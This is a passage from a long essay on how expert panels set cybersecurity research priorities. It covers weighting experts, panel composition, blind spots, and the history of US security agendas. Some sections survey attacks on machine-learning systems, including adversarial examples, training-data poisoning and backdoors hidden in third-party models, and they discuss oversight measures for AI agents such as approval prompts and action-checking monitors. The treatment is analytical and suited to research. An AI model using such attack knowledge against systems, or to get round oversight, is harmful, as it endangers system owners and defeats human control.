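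Experts could do fairly well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score. This score compares each expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the span of the panel's answers, and rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organiser can choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score.

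Here is an invented panel of three experts who have answered ten seed questions, with no cut-off:

| Expert | True values below range / lower part / upper part / above range | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 77% |
| B | 2 / 3 / 3 / 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 23% |
| C | 4 / 2 / 1 / 3 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.03% |

Expert C gives the most precise answers but is wrong most often, so C's precision adds almost nothing to C's weight. Suppose the organiser asks about a future attack, and the experts' answers imply chances of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Weighting the experts equally gives a combined estimate of 53 per cent, while the model's weights give 27 per cent.

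With only ten seed questions, though, a single answer can change the weights substantially. If one of the true values that fell just below B's range had fallen just inside it, B's calibration score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.31 and B's share of the weight from 23 to 48 per cent. That small difference on an unrelated question would have raised the panel's forecast from 27 to 34 per cent.

Unequal weights also make the panel's average less precise if the three experts' errors are independent and equally large. In that case, A's large weight would make the average only about as precise as that of 1.5 equally weighted people. The loss is worth accepting if A really is much better, which depends on whether skill on seed questions carries over to other questions. Dalkey's experiments provide some evidence. When he divided 20 almanac questions into odd and even ones, students' accuracy on one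 half correlated with their accuracy on the other at about 0.4 to 0.6, so the students did differ in skill, but chance hid much of the difference.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights will look good on the seed questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions with known answers. Studies rarely have these, because organisers usually convene panels to estimate things nobody can measure. Researchers instead set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

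Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their performance on the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Across 14 studies, performance weights had no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weights. If an expert got the missing question badly wrong, removing it raises that expert's weight in the prediction of its answer.

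Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, used larger splits. In 33 studies, they set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better overall than equal weights in 26 of the studies. They made the panel's distributions about twice as informative, but their calibration on the held-back questions was worse.

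Someone who needs a usable estimate may accept a narrower range that misses the true answer more often. Such a range may serve a security funder poorly, because funders often care most about how bad things could get. It also matters that the test comes partly from the model's inventor, although anyone can use the method of splitting the questions.

The seed questions are a harder problem, because experts who know last year's figures on software flaws may have no special insight into attacks that nobody has yet tried. Splitting the seed questions into one set for weighting the experts and another for testing those weights cannot reveal this, because both sets contain the same kind of question.

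### Which security experts to believe

Cybersecurity researchers have used the classical model for quantities that are expensive to measure. For example, in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) used seed questions to weight specialists' estimates of how often attackers would manage to run their own code on a machine under various combinations of defences. Such estimates can help set priorities because they show which defences the better-calibrated specialists expect to make a difference.

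Most organisers have no seed questions and choose people by reputation, job title or years of experience. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014) compared people's calibration with their experience, their self-rated expertise and how closely they agreed with other respondents, using four cybersecurity surveys with 271 respondents in total. Agreement was a reasonable guide to calibration, but experience and self-rated expertise were not.

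Dalkey similarly found that whenever he picked out the students who rated themselves most competent, they did no better than the whole group. The average self-rating did help predict which questions the group would get right, so people seem to judge a question's difficulty better than they judge themselves against their peers. Their difficulty in comparing themselves with peers is a concern for agenda surveys, because several let respondents choose the topics on which they consider themselves experts.

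Judging experts by how much they agree with their colleagues is also risky, because it favors people who share their field's mistakes over outsiders who don't. Seed questions can reveal such mistakes, at least when the mistakes affect quantities that somebody has measured.

### Talking without having to agree

Ecologists and risk researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to keep the benefits of discussion while avoiding the pressure to conform. Experts first research a question and answer it privately, giving their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and clear up differences over what the question means. Finally, they make a second private estimate,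 and the organiser averages these estimates without requiring the experts to reach a consensus.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 physical and biological events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, then scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The groups' combined judgments almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion stage improved them further. The procedure closely resembles that of the nominal groups that did about as well as Delphi in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment. Its attention to wording should help in security, where two people rating "supply-chain attacks" may have quite different events in mind.

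### From facts to priorities

All of these experiments deal with facts or near-term events. Dalkey said that his work had not tested value judgments, although organisations were already using Delphi to set objectives and divide points among them. He suggested three signs that such judgments have some substance: people don't answer arbitrarily, their answers converge after feedback, and two similar groups reach similar results. However, a panel whose members share a prejudice could show all three signs.

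The Japanese survey hints that a second round changes priorities very little. Yokoo and colleagues report that about 96 per cent of individual importance ratings didn't change, and Yokoo and Koshiba found a noticeable shift in the average rating for only about 2 per cent of topics. The rating scale had only four levels, which hides small changes of mind. Even so, an organiser who mainly wants a ranking by importance might do better to skip the second round and spend the money on recruiting more people for the first.

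Anyone choosing a method now for forecasts decades ahead cannot wait to see whether the forecasts come true. Wright and Rowe therefore recommend judging methods for medium- and long-term forecasting on other criteria as well as accuracy. An organiser can still test part of the panel's judgment by splitting a priority into its components. For example, a panel that would fund software supply chain protection ahead of privacy research presumably believes something about how often supply chain attacks succeed, what they cost and how many of them a given defence would stop. Some of those figures exist and can be used for seed questions, though no seed question can establish which of the two areas deserves more money.

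## How membership changes the answer

Feedback and weighting can only work with the opinions that members bring to the panel. Researchers test how much those opinions depend on background by asking people from different fields to judge the same items. The best-controlled comparisons are in medicine, because several kinds of doctor often treat the same condition and disagree about how. Security has no comparable set of studies.

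*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies of differences between members of the same medical panel and 30 that compared two or more panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than their colleagues who don't perform it did. People who had to meet a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than outsiders were. Differences between countries followed no clear pattern, and there was little general evidence about which characteristics of members matter, apart from specialty.

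None of this shows who is right. Surgeons may favour an operation because they have seen it work or because they earn their living from it, and their ratings don't show which. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions. That is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that mixed panels are more accurate.

The mix of members can decide a panel's verdict. Suppose a nine-member RAND appropriateness panel approves a procedure if the median rating is 7 or more, and everyone who performs the procedure rates it 8 while everyone else rates it 5. With five performers on the panel the median is 8, and with four it is 5. Replacing one performer with a non-performer would therefore reverse the verdict, even though the mean would fall by only a third of a point.

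### Specialists on their own technology

Technology foresight surveys allow a different comparison, between respondents who know a topic well and those who know it slightly. Japan's fifth national survey, which Germany repeated, included both groups. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, concluded that the survey would be more reliable if only experts answered. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, gave nearly the opposite advice after studying the German survey of 1993 and an Austrian one of 1998.

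Tichy found that respondents who said they knew more about a topic were more optimistic about it. Top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributed the optimism to their personal involvement and a tendency to underestimate how hard it is to implement an invention and get people to adopt it. The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, presumably because technical knowledge helps least there. Many security proposals are organisational, such as getting companies to install updates faster, so specialists may be especially likely to be too optimistic about them.

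Most of the forecast dates had probably not arrived when Tichy wrote, so the "bias" is mainly a difference between top experts' answers and other respondents'. It was not yet clear which group was more accurate.

Both recommendations could be sound, because specialists' forecasts may vary less but share a bias. Suppose specialists' forecasts are four years too early on average, with an independent random error of three years each. Generalists have no shared bias, but each has an independent random error of six years. A single specialist is then typically off by five years and a single generalist by six. With ten people in each group, the specialists' average is typically off by about 4.1 years and the generalists' by 1.9. The specialists would still look like the better panel because their answers would be closer together. Real generalists may also share a bias, which would reduce or eliminate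 their advantage as a group.

Specialists can also be too pessimistic about technological progress. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* criticises scientists who say such progress is very hard to predict yet feel sure that a particular technology can't arrive soon. In security this is often the more dangerous mistake, since defenders who expect an attack in twenty years have little reason to prepare for it now.

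Tichy still considered self-rating an acceptable way to select experts, though it was a poor guide to calibration in Holm and colleagues' cybersecurity surveys.

### Three routes to a blind spot

A disciplinary blind spot is a problem that a panel omits or underrates because the field that studies it is absent or barely represented. The organisers may not have invited anyone from that field, may have left its problems off the list of items to rate, or may have left out the rating criterion that would make those problems look important. The panel members may also have all been trained to see the subject in the same way. Inviting an economist achieves little if the list is already closed, and adding items to the list doesn't help much if every rater has the same training.

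Research on AI security and cryptography has examples of each. Most concern a whole research community rather than one panel, but panels recruit from these communities and take on their habits.

### Leaving out the people who run the systems

Much of the large academic literature on attacking machine learning concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a model produce the wrong output. To find the best alteration, researchers often compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the model's output.

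At a research seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". A team from two universities and three companies followed this up in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). They searched a public database of AI failures and found no incident involving adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which had returned uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

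This evidence can't rule out cleverer attacks, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among those it was uncertain about. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

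Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access outsiders have to their models and data. They then compared the answers with what academic papers assume:

| Type of attack | Assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling a model whose internals the attacker can see | A common assumption | Possible for 4.1% |
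| Fooling a model through its inputs alone | 100 to 1,000 queries in 8 of 11 papers | 4.8% allow that many; about 16% allow fewer than 100, and about 16% allow unlimited queries |
| Corrupting the training data | Attacker alters 10–30% of the data in most papers | At most 10.7% take that share of their data from public sources |
| Hiding a backdoor in a model that the victim then adapts | 12 of 32 papers | 48.1% adapt models from third parties |

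Each of the six types of attack that Grosse and colleagues examined was possible against at least one system in the survey, so the academics were studying real threats, though they mostly assumed an attacker with more access than companies usually give. The respondents worked directly with models in 2023, and the survey excluded people who used only products such as ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to today's chatbots and agents.

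Practitioners and academics also focus on different attacks. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most academic work on attacks deals with fooling a finished model, whereas practitioners are most concerned about corrupted training data and stolen models. But the same paper cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24 per cent of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack, and it adds that attacks are considerably more frequent than many practitioners realise.

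More recent evidence from finance is thin but similar. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, interviewed six people and surveyed 14 at banks and consultancies. Four of the 14 said they had directly encountered adversarial risks, but the sample is far too small to estimate a rate for the industry. The researchers concluded that defenders underestimate what attackers can do. They found only 12 relevant academic studies among 330 publications and called this literature "benchmark-heavy and operations-light", meaning it measures accuracy on test data and rarely examines daily use.

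A panel of only academics or only practitioners will therefore tend to miss something that the other group would notice. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people because they had published papers. In this field, that approach would select people used to assuming that the attacker has generous access. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that misaligned research objectives considerably hindered work on making models robust for a decade. Researchers pursued better scores with improvised defences, and later tests found most of these flawed. If that is right, a long publication record from those years is weak evidence that someone knows what to fund next.

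### Costs and users missing from the form

Critics often say that early cybersecurity agendas neglected economics and usability. Recent AI security research has similar gaps, and for these there are counts.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Attack papers typically counted queries to the model instead. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first of the top four to submit a solution, and the winner was the last. An attacker who pays staff by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's method. An economist on a panel would have nowhere to record this objection if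 the panel's form defined the cost of an attack as the number of queries.

Usability is a current problem for AI agents, which run commands, edit files and browse the web for a user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared academic proposals with 21 agent systems deployed as of April 2026. Sixteen systems let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked users to approve individual actions, and 14 let them write rules. By the researchers' count, no system labeled each piece of data by how far the agent should trust it, an approach covered in eight papers, and none used a model to check the agent's actions against the user's request, which five papers covered.

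Wang and colleagues say academics study those two undeployed mechanisms most, but their own figures don't support this, because 13 papers dealt with user-written rules. Wide deployment also doesn't show that a mechanism works. Their argument about users is stronger. A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests, and they cite browser research in which people clicked through more than 90 per cent of certificate warnings without reading them. Only five papers studied approval requests, although most deployed systems use them. A panel of computer scientists could rate "human approval of risky actions" highly without anyone asking whether users would read the requests.

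Medical organisers have faced a similar problem when describing patients for a panel to judge. Murphy, Black and colleagues, in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, advise them to choose the details carefully and to consult the clinicians on the panel as well as the literature. A security organiser could ask a usability researcher and an economist to help write the items and scales. This has to happen before the rating, or any additions will come too late, as they did for O'Brien and colleagues.

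### Shared training and the breaking of SIKE

People with different training may see different dangers in the same system. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in which a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning was not. The paper suggests that security professionals see data as something to protect, while machine learning professionals see it as a resource to analyse.

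The survey is too small to be strong evidence. The link between work experience in security and concern had a p-value of 0.035, and the link between work experience in machine learning and concern had one of 0.056. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold but are hardly different. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, which left only two for comparison. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited partly at a cybersecurity conference, where people probably worry about attacks more than most.

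Cryptography has a better-documented case in SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers and built on a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains how it worked. Two people each take a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves, mathematical objects common in cryptography. Each publishes the curve where their walk ended, along with extra information the other needs. Each then walks on from the other's end point, and both arrive at the same curve, which serves as their secret key.

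In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Catholic University of Leuven, found a way to retrace the walk. They combined one person's starting curve with the published end curve to form a more complicated object, an abelian surface. Using the extra information and a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani, they could tell which step of the walk came next. Kani had published the theorem in 1997, 14 years before the method they broke was introduced. Castryck said that once they had found the theorem, working out the attack took a day or two.

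The first version of the attack broke the weakest recommended setting in about an hour on one processor core. The three stronger settings took about 2, 8 and 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022). The same code solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes.

SIKE was a candidate in an international competition that the US standards agency NIST launched in 2017, not the choice of a small panel meeting in private. Outsiders could study the candidates and try to break them, and there was a cash prize for breaking SIKE. The weakness still went unnoticed for years. An open competition doesn't direct people with the right knowledge to look in the right place.

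The knowledge needed to break SIKE was already in the field, and even one person had it all, but nobody had applied it to this problem. SIKE is therefore a less clear example of a missing discipline than it first appears. Kristin Lauter, a mathematician who helped develop this branch of cryptography, had also worked on abelian surfaces. She told Quanta Magazine, "shame on me for not thinking about it". Castryck and Decru were insiders too. Decru had been trying to extend the method, and Castryck called SIKE one of their favourite systems. Adding a pure mathematician to a panel might have changed nothing unless somebody had also asked that person to attack the scheme.

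The competition did keep NIST from standardising a broken scheme. NIST had already picked four winners and was still considering SIKE when the attack appeared, and it then decided against SIKE, according to SoS-VO's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidate Cracked*. In the previous round, Ward Beullens of IBM had broken another candidate, Rainbow, in a weekend, also by looking at the underlying maths from a new angle. A panel that rates proposals once and then disbands has no equivalent period in which people try to prove it wrong.

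### What specialists know

There is a good case for keeping panels expert. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate. Effort and structured reasoning improved their predictions, but they remained well below the economists' level. The study comes from economics and compares experts with the general public, so it is evidence against asking the public about security, but it is little evidence on whether an economist should join a panel of engineers.

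Specialists are especially valuable for judging feasibility. A usability researcher may know that people ignore warnings but not whether a proposed cryptographic method could run on a phone. But specialists can still misjudge which technologies will succeed. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) compared a foresight exercise on medical devices with outcomes five years later and found that the experts had backed some failures and missed some successes. The researchers attributed these errors partly to the experts' motives and partly to their difficulty in thinking about what a device does separately from its current form.

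Broad panels can rank an unfamiliar danger too low because many of their members are rating a subject they don't understand. Suppose four of 20 raters understand a problem and score it 9 out of 10, while the other 16 give it a cautious 5. The problem averages 5.8 and ranks well below a familiar one that everyone scores 7.

Letting people skip items avoids this but leaves few raters for each item, which is what made O'Brien and colleagues' ranking so unstable. It also leaves each subject to the people most involved in it. In Tichy's surveys those people were the most optimistic, and in medicine they favour their own procedures. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking different people different questions. Specialists could judge whether the work is feasible, people who run systems could judge how often the security problem arises, and the whole panel could judge how much the harm matters.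 Publishing each group's answers separately would show a funder where the groups disagree, which a single average hides.

### Choosing the members

Since Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence beyond specialty, most advice on recruitment rests on experience and argument.

**By discipline.** The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends variety in age, wealth, education, career path, scientific specialism, culture, religion, country, language, economic philosophy and political perspective. A panel of 30 can't cover every combination of these 11 characteristics, since even two categories for each would give 2,048. Specialism and career path are sensible priorities for a security panel, because the medical studies support varying specialism and the dispute over machine learning attacks supports varying career path.

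The organisers of the heart and hysterectomy panels asked professional bodies to nominate people, then drew members at random from those names. This guards against the cliques that Gordon feared personal recommendations would produce. But random selection can't bring in a field that none of the nominating bodies represents, so the organisers of a security panel would need to ask bodies outside computer science as well.

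**By publication or experience.** A rule based on published work is easy to check, but it favours academics and established topics. Saeri and colleagues accepted experts with either at least two years' work on AI risk or at least three substantial academic contributions, and 84 per cent had both. Yet of the 211 people whose region is known, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Nine worked for companies developing the most advanced AI, and 12 worked for governments. A rule that sounds neutral can still produce a lopsided panel if the people who meet it, or hear about the survey, are concentrated in a few places.

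Some organisers reserve places for each group with an interest in the result. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a Delphi study on European AI policy whose 29 members came from different groups. Some qualified through their publications, and others through their posts in the European Commission department that handles digital policy. A varied panel was well suited to the first round, which was meant to find the issues on which experts disagreed most.

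Reserved places work less well for measuring what each group thinks. If a panel of 24 has four members from each of six groups, and individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.71 points, so only a very large disagreement would stand out. Four people are still enough to put a neglected problem on the list and explain why it matters, but only if the organisers invite them before the list is final.

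## What became of cybersecurity agendas written by small panels

Two cases in American cybersecurity are old enough for us to trace what happened to the panels' priorities. Around 1970, two defence panels recommended a way of building secure computers that later became a government standard. From the late 1990s, officials who fund security research published lists of the field's hardest problems, which other groups have since updated. All these groups wrote joint reports and published no ratings, so nobody can measure how closely their members agreed.

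### The Ware and Anderson panels

The armed forces first protected their computers by isolating them. Time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once, often from distant terminals, made this impractical. In October 1967 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, set up a task force to work out how to protect classified information on shared machines. Its chairman was Willis Ware of RAND, the institute where the Delphi method began.

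*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) names 23 members of a steering group and two panels, one on policy and one on technology. Eleven worked for the government, ten of them in defence or intelligence. Most of the others came from defence contractors and research institutes. One member came from IBM and two from universities, but none came from a bank, an insurer or an airline.

The panels' advice in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) ranged from hardware and terminals to staff and certification. An appendix turned the military's classification system into formal rules that a computer could apply. The first edition contained only information available in a well-stocked technical library, but the Defense Department classified it because readers would take a report by a group with government members for official policy. Few people outside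 defence could read it until 1975.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote that the Ware report had not had its intended impact. He thought it might have done harm, because a system could meet its criteria and still be insecure. Ware (2000) credited it with launching computer security within the Defense Department. Neither man was neutral, since Anderson was arguing for a new programme and Ware was assessing his own work.

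Anderson's study came from a panel of ten that met six times in 1972 to write a research plan for the US Air Force. Anderson and two others had sat on Ware's technical panel, and Ware had thanked two more for their help, so half of Anderson's panel had worked on Ware's report. None of the ten came from IBM or another mainstream computer maker.

A working group of Air Force officers gave the panel the problem of letting people with different security clearances share one computer safely. The panel's main concern was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. It concluded that adding security to existing systems would not stop such a person. "Tiger teams", groups who tried to break into systems to test them, had succeeded in every known case. Even if a team failed, that would not prove the system was secure, because the team could have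 missed a flaw.

The panel wanted designers to start with a precise model of who may see what, then enforce it in a small core of the system, known as a reference monitor. The core must check every attempt to reach data, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse completely. If a program run by someone with Secret clearance tries to open a Top Secret file, the core compares the user's clearance with the file's classification and blocks access. A bug elsewhere in the operating system can't override that decision, so engineers can concentrate on verifying the core. The panel thought its plan might cut 20 to 40 per cent from the cost of running Air Force computers that handled classified data, because the Air Force would need fewer separate machines, guarded terminals and clearances.

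### The Orange Book

*Ten Unsolved Problems in Information Assurance* (Landwehr, 2001) gives a timeline that runs from the Anderson report, through a decade of experiments with security kernels, to the "Orange Book", the Defense Department's criteria for grading secure computer products. The idea also passed through people such as Roger Schell, the Air Force major who managed Anderson's study and later became deputy director of the centre that wrote the criteria. The criteria went through several drafts before the orange-covered version of August 1983, according to *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a participant's retrospective.

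The criteria had seven classes, from D (minimal protection) to A1. Products in class B1 and above had to label their data with security levels and enforce them. B3 required the kind of core that Anderson's panel had described. A1 added no features to B3, but the maker had to specify the design mathematically and prove that it obeyed the security model. Customers who paid more for A1 therefore gained only greater confidence in the product.

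Only a handful of products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a product for that class under Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel, but cancelled it in 1990 before putting it on sale. The INFOSEC Research Council's *Hard Problem List* (2005), from a group of government research funders, gives several reasons why verified systems did not spread. Full verification cost too much for any core that also did what users needed. Evaluations were too slow to keep up with patches and upgrades. Customers also needed products that worked with their existing software and networks, and makers had little commercial reason to offer strong security.

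One verdict on this history is that the engineering was sound but buyers rejected it. Later experience supports the principle of designing security in from the start. According to the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a report from a US advisory body, developers have widely adopted programming languages that rule out whole types of security flaw, largely because the languages also make them more productive. An A1 certificate never gave buyers that kind of immediate benefit.

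The other criticism is that the defence panels' view of security did not suit commercial customers. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. For example, a company wants to stop the same employee from both ordering goods and approving the payment, and labelling files Secret or Top Secret does little to prevent that.

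Anderson's panel noted that computer makers dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. This gave the Air Force a reason to distrust existing products, but it also suggested that few other customers would pay for better ones.

The original problem also became less pressing. Landwehr's charts show computing moving from large shared machines around 1970 to networked workstations by 1990. An organisation that can afford a separate computer for secret work has less need for one that people with different clearances can share. When the panel estimated savings, it assumed that computers would stay expensive.

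Both verdicts can be right. The panel gave the Air Force a defensible answer to a narrow question, and officials then built a general product standard around it. No member was well placed to say what a bank would pay for, a disciplinary blind spot like those described earlier. But the Air Force had not asked about banks, so inviting a banker in 1972 might have changed little.

### Who wrote the hard-problem lists

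The INFOSEC Research Council brings together managers from the main US government agencies that fund security research. *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List* (Maughan, 2006) dates the Council to 1996. The Council's first list of hard problems came from government workshops in 1997 and 1998 and was published in 1999. The National Academies date this list to 1995, which must be wrong if the Council began in 1996.

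For the 2005 list, the Council convened a study panel, which gathered views from Council members and from specialists in universities, industry and government. The panel condensed these into eight problems. Each had to matter to the government's work and be unlikely to be solved within five to ten years without a concerted research effort. The document names seven outside reviewers but not the panel's members, and it contains no scores or votes.

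The reviewers did not see the final draft, which contains at least one technical error. More than a decade before NIST's competition to replace the public-key cryptography used to verify identities, the panel rightly warned that quantum computers might one day break it. But the panel also suggested that elliptic-curve cryptography might be safer against quantum computers, although specialists already knew in 2005 that a large one would break that too.

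The Department of Homeland Security's *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research* (2009) took 15 months and had 82 named participants, who met in three workshops and held two remote sessions on each topic. They kept all eight problems from the 2005 list and added three. The larger group overlapped with the earlier one. It included three of the seven reviewers of the 2005 list and Maughan, the department's programme manager, who had presented that list to other officials. Another ten participants worked for SRI International, the contractor that organised the exercise.

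In 2025 a committee of 12 wrote the National Academies' list of ten problems. According to their National Academies biographies, most members were computer scientists and security managers, and many had experience at large technology companies. Two had held senior posts at DARPA (formerly ARPA). The committee consulted its government sponsor and outside experts, reviewed the earlier lists, and gave most weight to the impact of solving a problem. Unlike the 2005 panel, it could include problems of policy, incentives and everyday operation.

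None of the three later groups presented its numbering as a ranking, which was probably wise. When specialists at four Department of Energy laboratories wrote a research agenda for protecting infrastructure, they generally agreed on the topics but less on their order. An unranked list is easier to defend, but a funder who can afford only three topics must then make the hardest choice, which ones to fund, without the panel's help.

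### The four lists compared

The lists use different names for overlapping problems, so matching them takes some judgment. The table's last column follows the National Academies' account.

| Problem | 1999 | 2005 | 2009 | 2025 | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure communications | Listed | Dropped; remaining parts moved elsewhere | – | – | Largely solved in research; often badly implemented |
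| Denial of service | Listed | Narrowed to time-critical systems | Kept | – | Large providers protected; small ones exposed |
| Identity management | Part of communications | Added | Kept | – | Progress; controlling access to shared resources still hard |
| Detecting and managing attacks | Three entries | Insider threat; situational understanding | Both kept | Operational security | Open |
| Building secure systems | Three entries | One entry | Kept; evaluation added | Secure development; secure composition | Better languages and tools; general problem open |
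| Code from outside sources | Listed | Moved into secure systems | Malware and botnets added | Supply chain | Open |
| Controlled sharing and origin of information | Sharing | Origin | Kept | Joined with social media and disinformation | Open |
| Measuring security | Listed | Kept | Kept | Risk assessment and trust | Open |
| Mobile warfare | Listed | Split between two entries | – | – | Mainly a matter of implementation and standards |
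| Privacy | – | Added | Kept | Inside other entries | Open |
| Usability | – | – | Added | Human–system interactions | Open |
| Economic incentives | – | Out of scope | In an appendix | Added | Open |
| Computers that control physical equipment | – | Part of time-critical systems | As in 2005 | Added | Open |
| Artificial intelligence | – | – | – | Added | Open |

In 2005 the Council cut its list from 12 entries to eight, mostly by merging or narrowing them. It pointed out that leaving a problem off the new list did not mean anyone had solved it.

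The National Academies regard secure communications as a largely solved research problem because good cryptographic standards and technology are widely available. Organisations still make mistakes in using them, such as managing keys badly. The committee saw practical progress on identity in two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides a password, and in recovering lost accounts. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, no longer seriously threaten large providers, but small ones usually lack the same defences. Many other problems from the first two lists remain unsolved in practice, and greater scale and interconnection have made them worse.

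Much of the wording in the committee's comments on the first list comes from the Council's 2005 review. This includes the judgment that commercial intrusion detectors are "still riddled with false positives", which a reader could easily mistake for a finding from 2025. The committee's separate account of the past 20 years is better evidence of recent progress.

The committee's summary also leaves out three of the first list's 12 problems: combining components securely, developing highly assured systems, and measuring security. These closely match the first three entries on the committee's own list. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell that some of the field's most persistent problems were already on the first list.

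In 2005 the Council endorsed the goal that organisations should, within ten years, be able to quantify information security risk as well as they quantify financial risk. Twenty years later, the National Academies found few security measures that were reliable, repeatable and predictive.

The persistence of problems from one list to the next is weak evidence that separate panels would choose the same ones. Each group had read the earlier lists, and the 2009 group adopted the whole of the previous one. Some of the changes also reflect new instructions. A committee added economic incentives once it was allowed to consider them, so the addition doesn't show that they had become more important since 2005.

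### What the 2005 panel saw coming

The Council's 2005 list had a horizon of five to ten years. Readers can check its text for four subjects that later became prominent: ransomware, software supply chains, cloud services and economic incentives.

The document mentions neither ransomware nor the idea of encrypting a victim's files for money, although the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung had described this form of extortion in 1996. The panel did recognise the weakness that ransomware exploits. It wrote that keeping information available often matters more than keeping it secret, and that critical systems must recover quickly. But its proposals on availability dealt mainly with wireless networks, battlefield and emergency communications, and guaranteed capacity during an attack, and would have done little to help a hospital restore its records. The National Academies found that most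 companies still can't practically recover from a catastrophic failure, and that some pay a ransom because it is the cheapest option.

The panel came closer on software supply chains. It warned that someone could bribe insiders at reputable software companies to plant malicious code in products the government used, and that companies were moving programming work abroad. It also wanted trustworthy records of every change to a program. But it missed how much developers would build software from other people's components. A typical web application now uses hundreds of them, drawn from collections of more than a million. The panel worried mostly about a dishonest employee at a known supplier, but a buyer today may not know who wrote much of the code.

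The panel's appendix on identity gave a fair description of cloud services, without using the term "cloud", four months before Amazon launched its S3 storage service. It described a world in which people treat vast remote resources as "virtual extensions of local computing". The panel used this description only to explain why checking identities would get harder, and did not discuss what would happen if thousands of organisations came to depend on a few providers.

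The panel understood the problem of economic incentives but excluded it. It wrote that market forces and the demand for speed and low cost kept good security research out of products, then said that economic and legal issues were outside the report's scope. Its section on measurement uses two ideas from insurance economics, that the customers most at risk buy the most protection and that people who feel protected may take more risks. An economist on the panel could not have added incentives to the list unless the Council had also changed the panel's instructions.

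The panel described several underlying weaknesses well but was much worse at predicting how attackers would exploit them or how the software business would change. A research funder could still have used its advice on recovery or code records, but someone planning defences against the next decade's attacks would have needed more.

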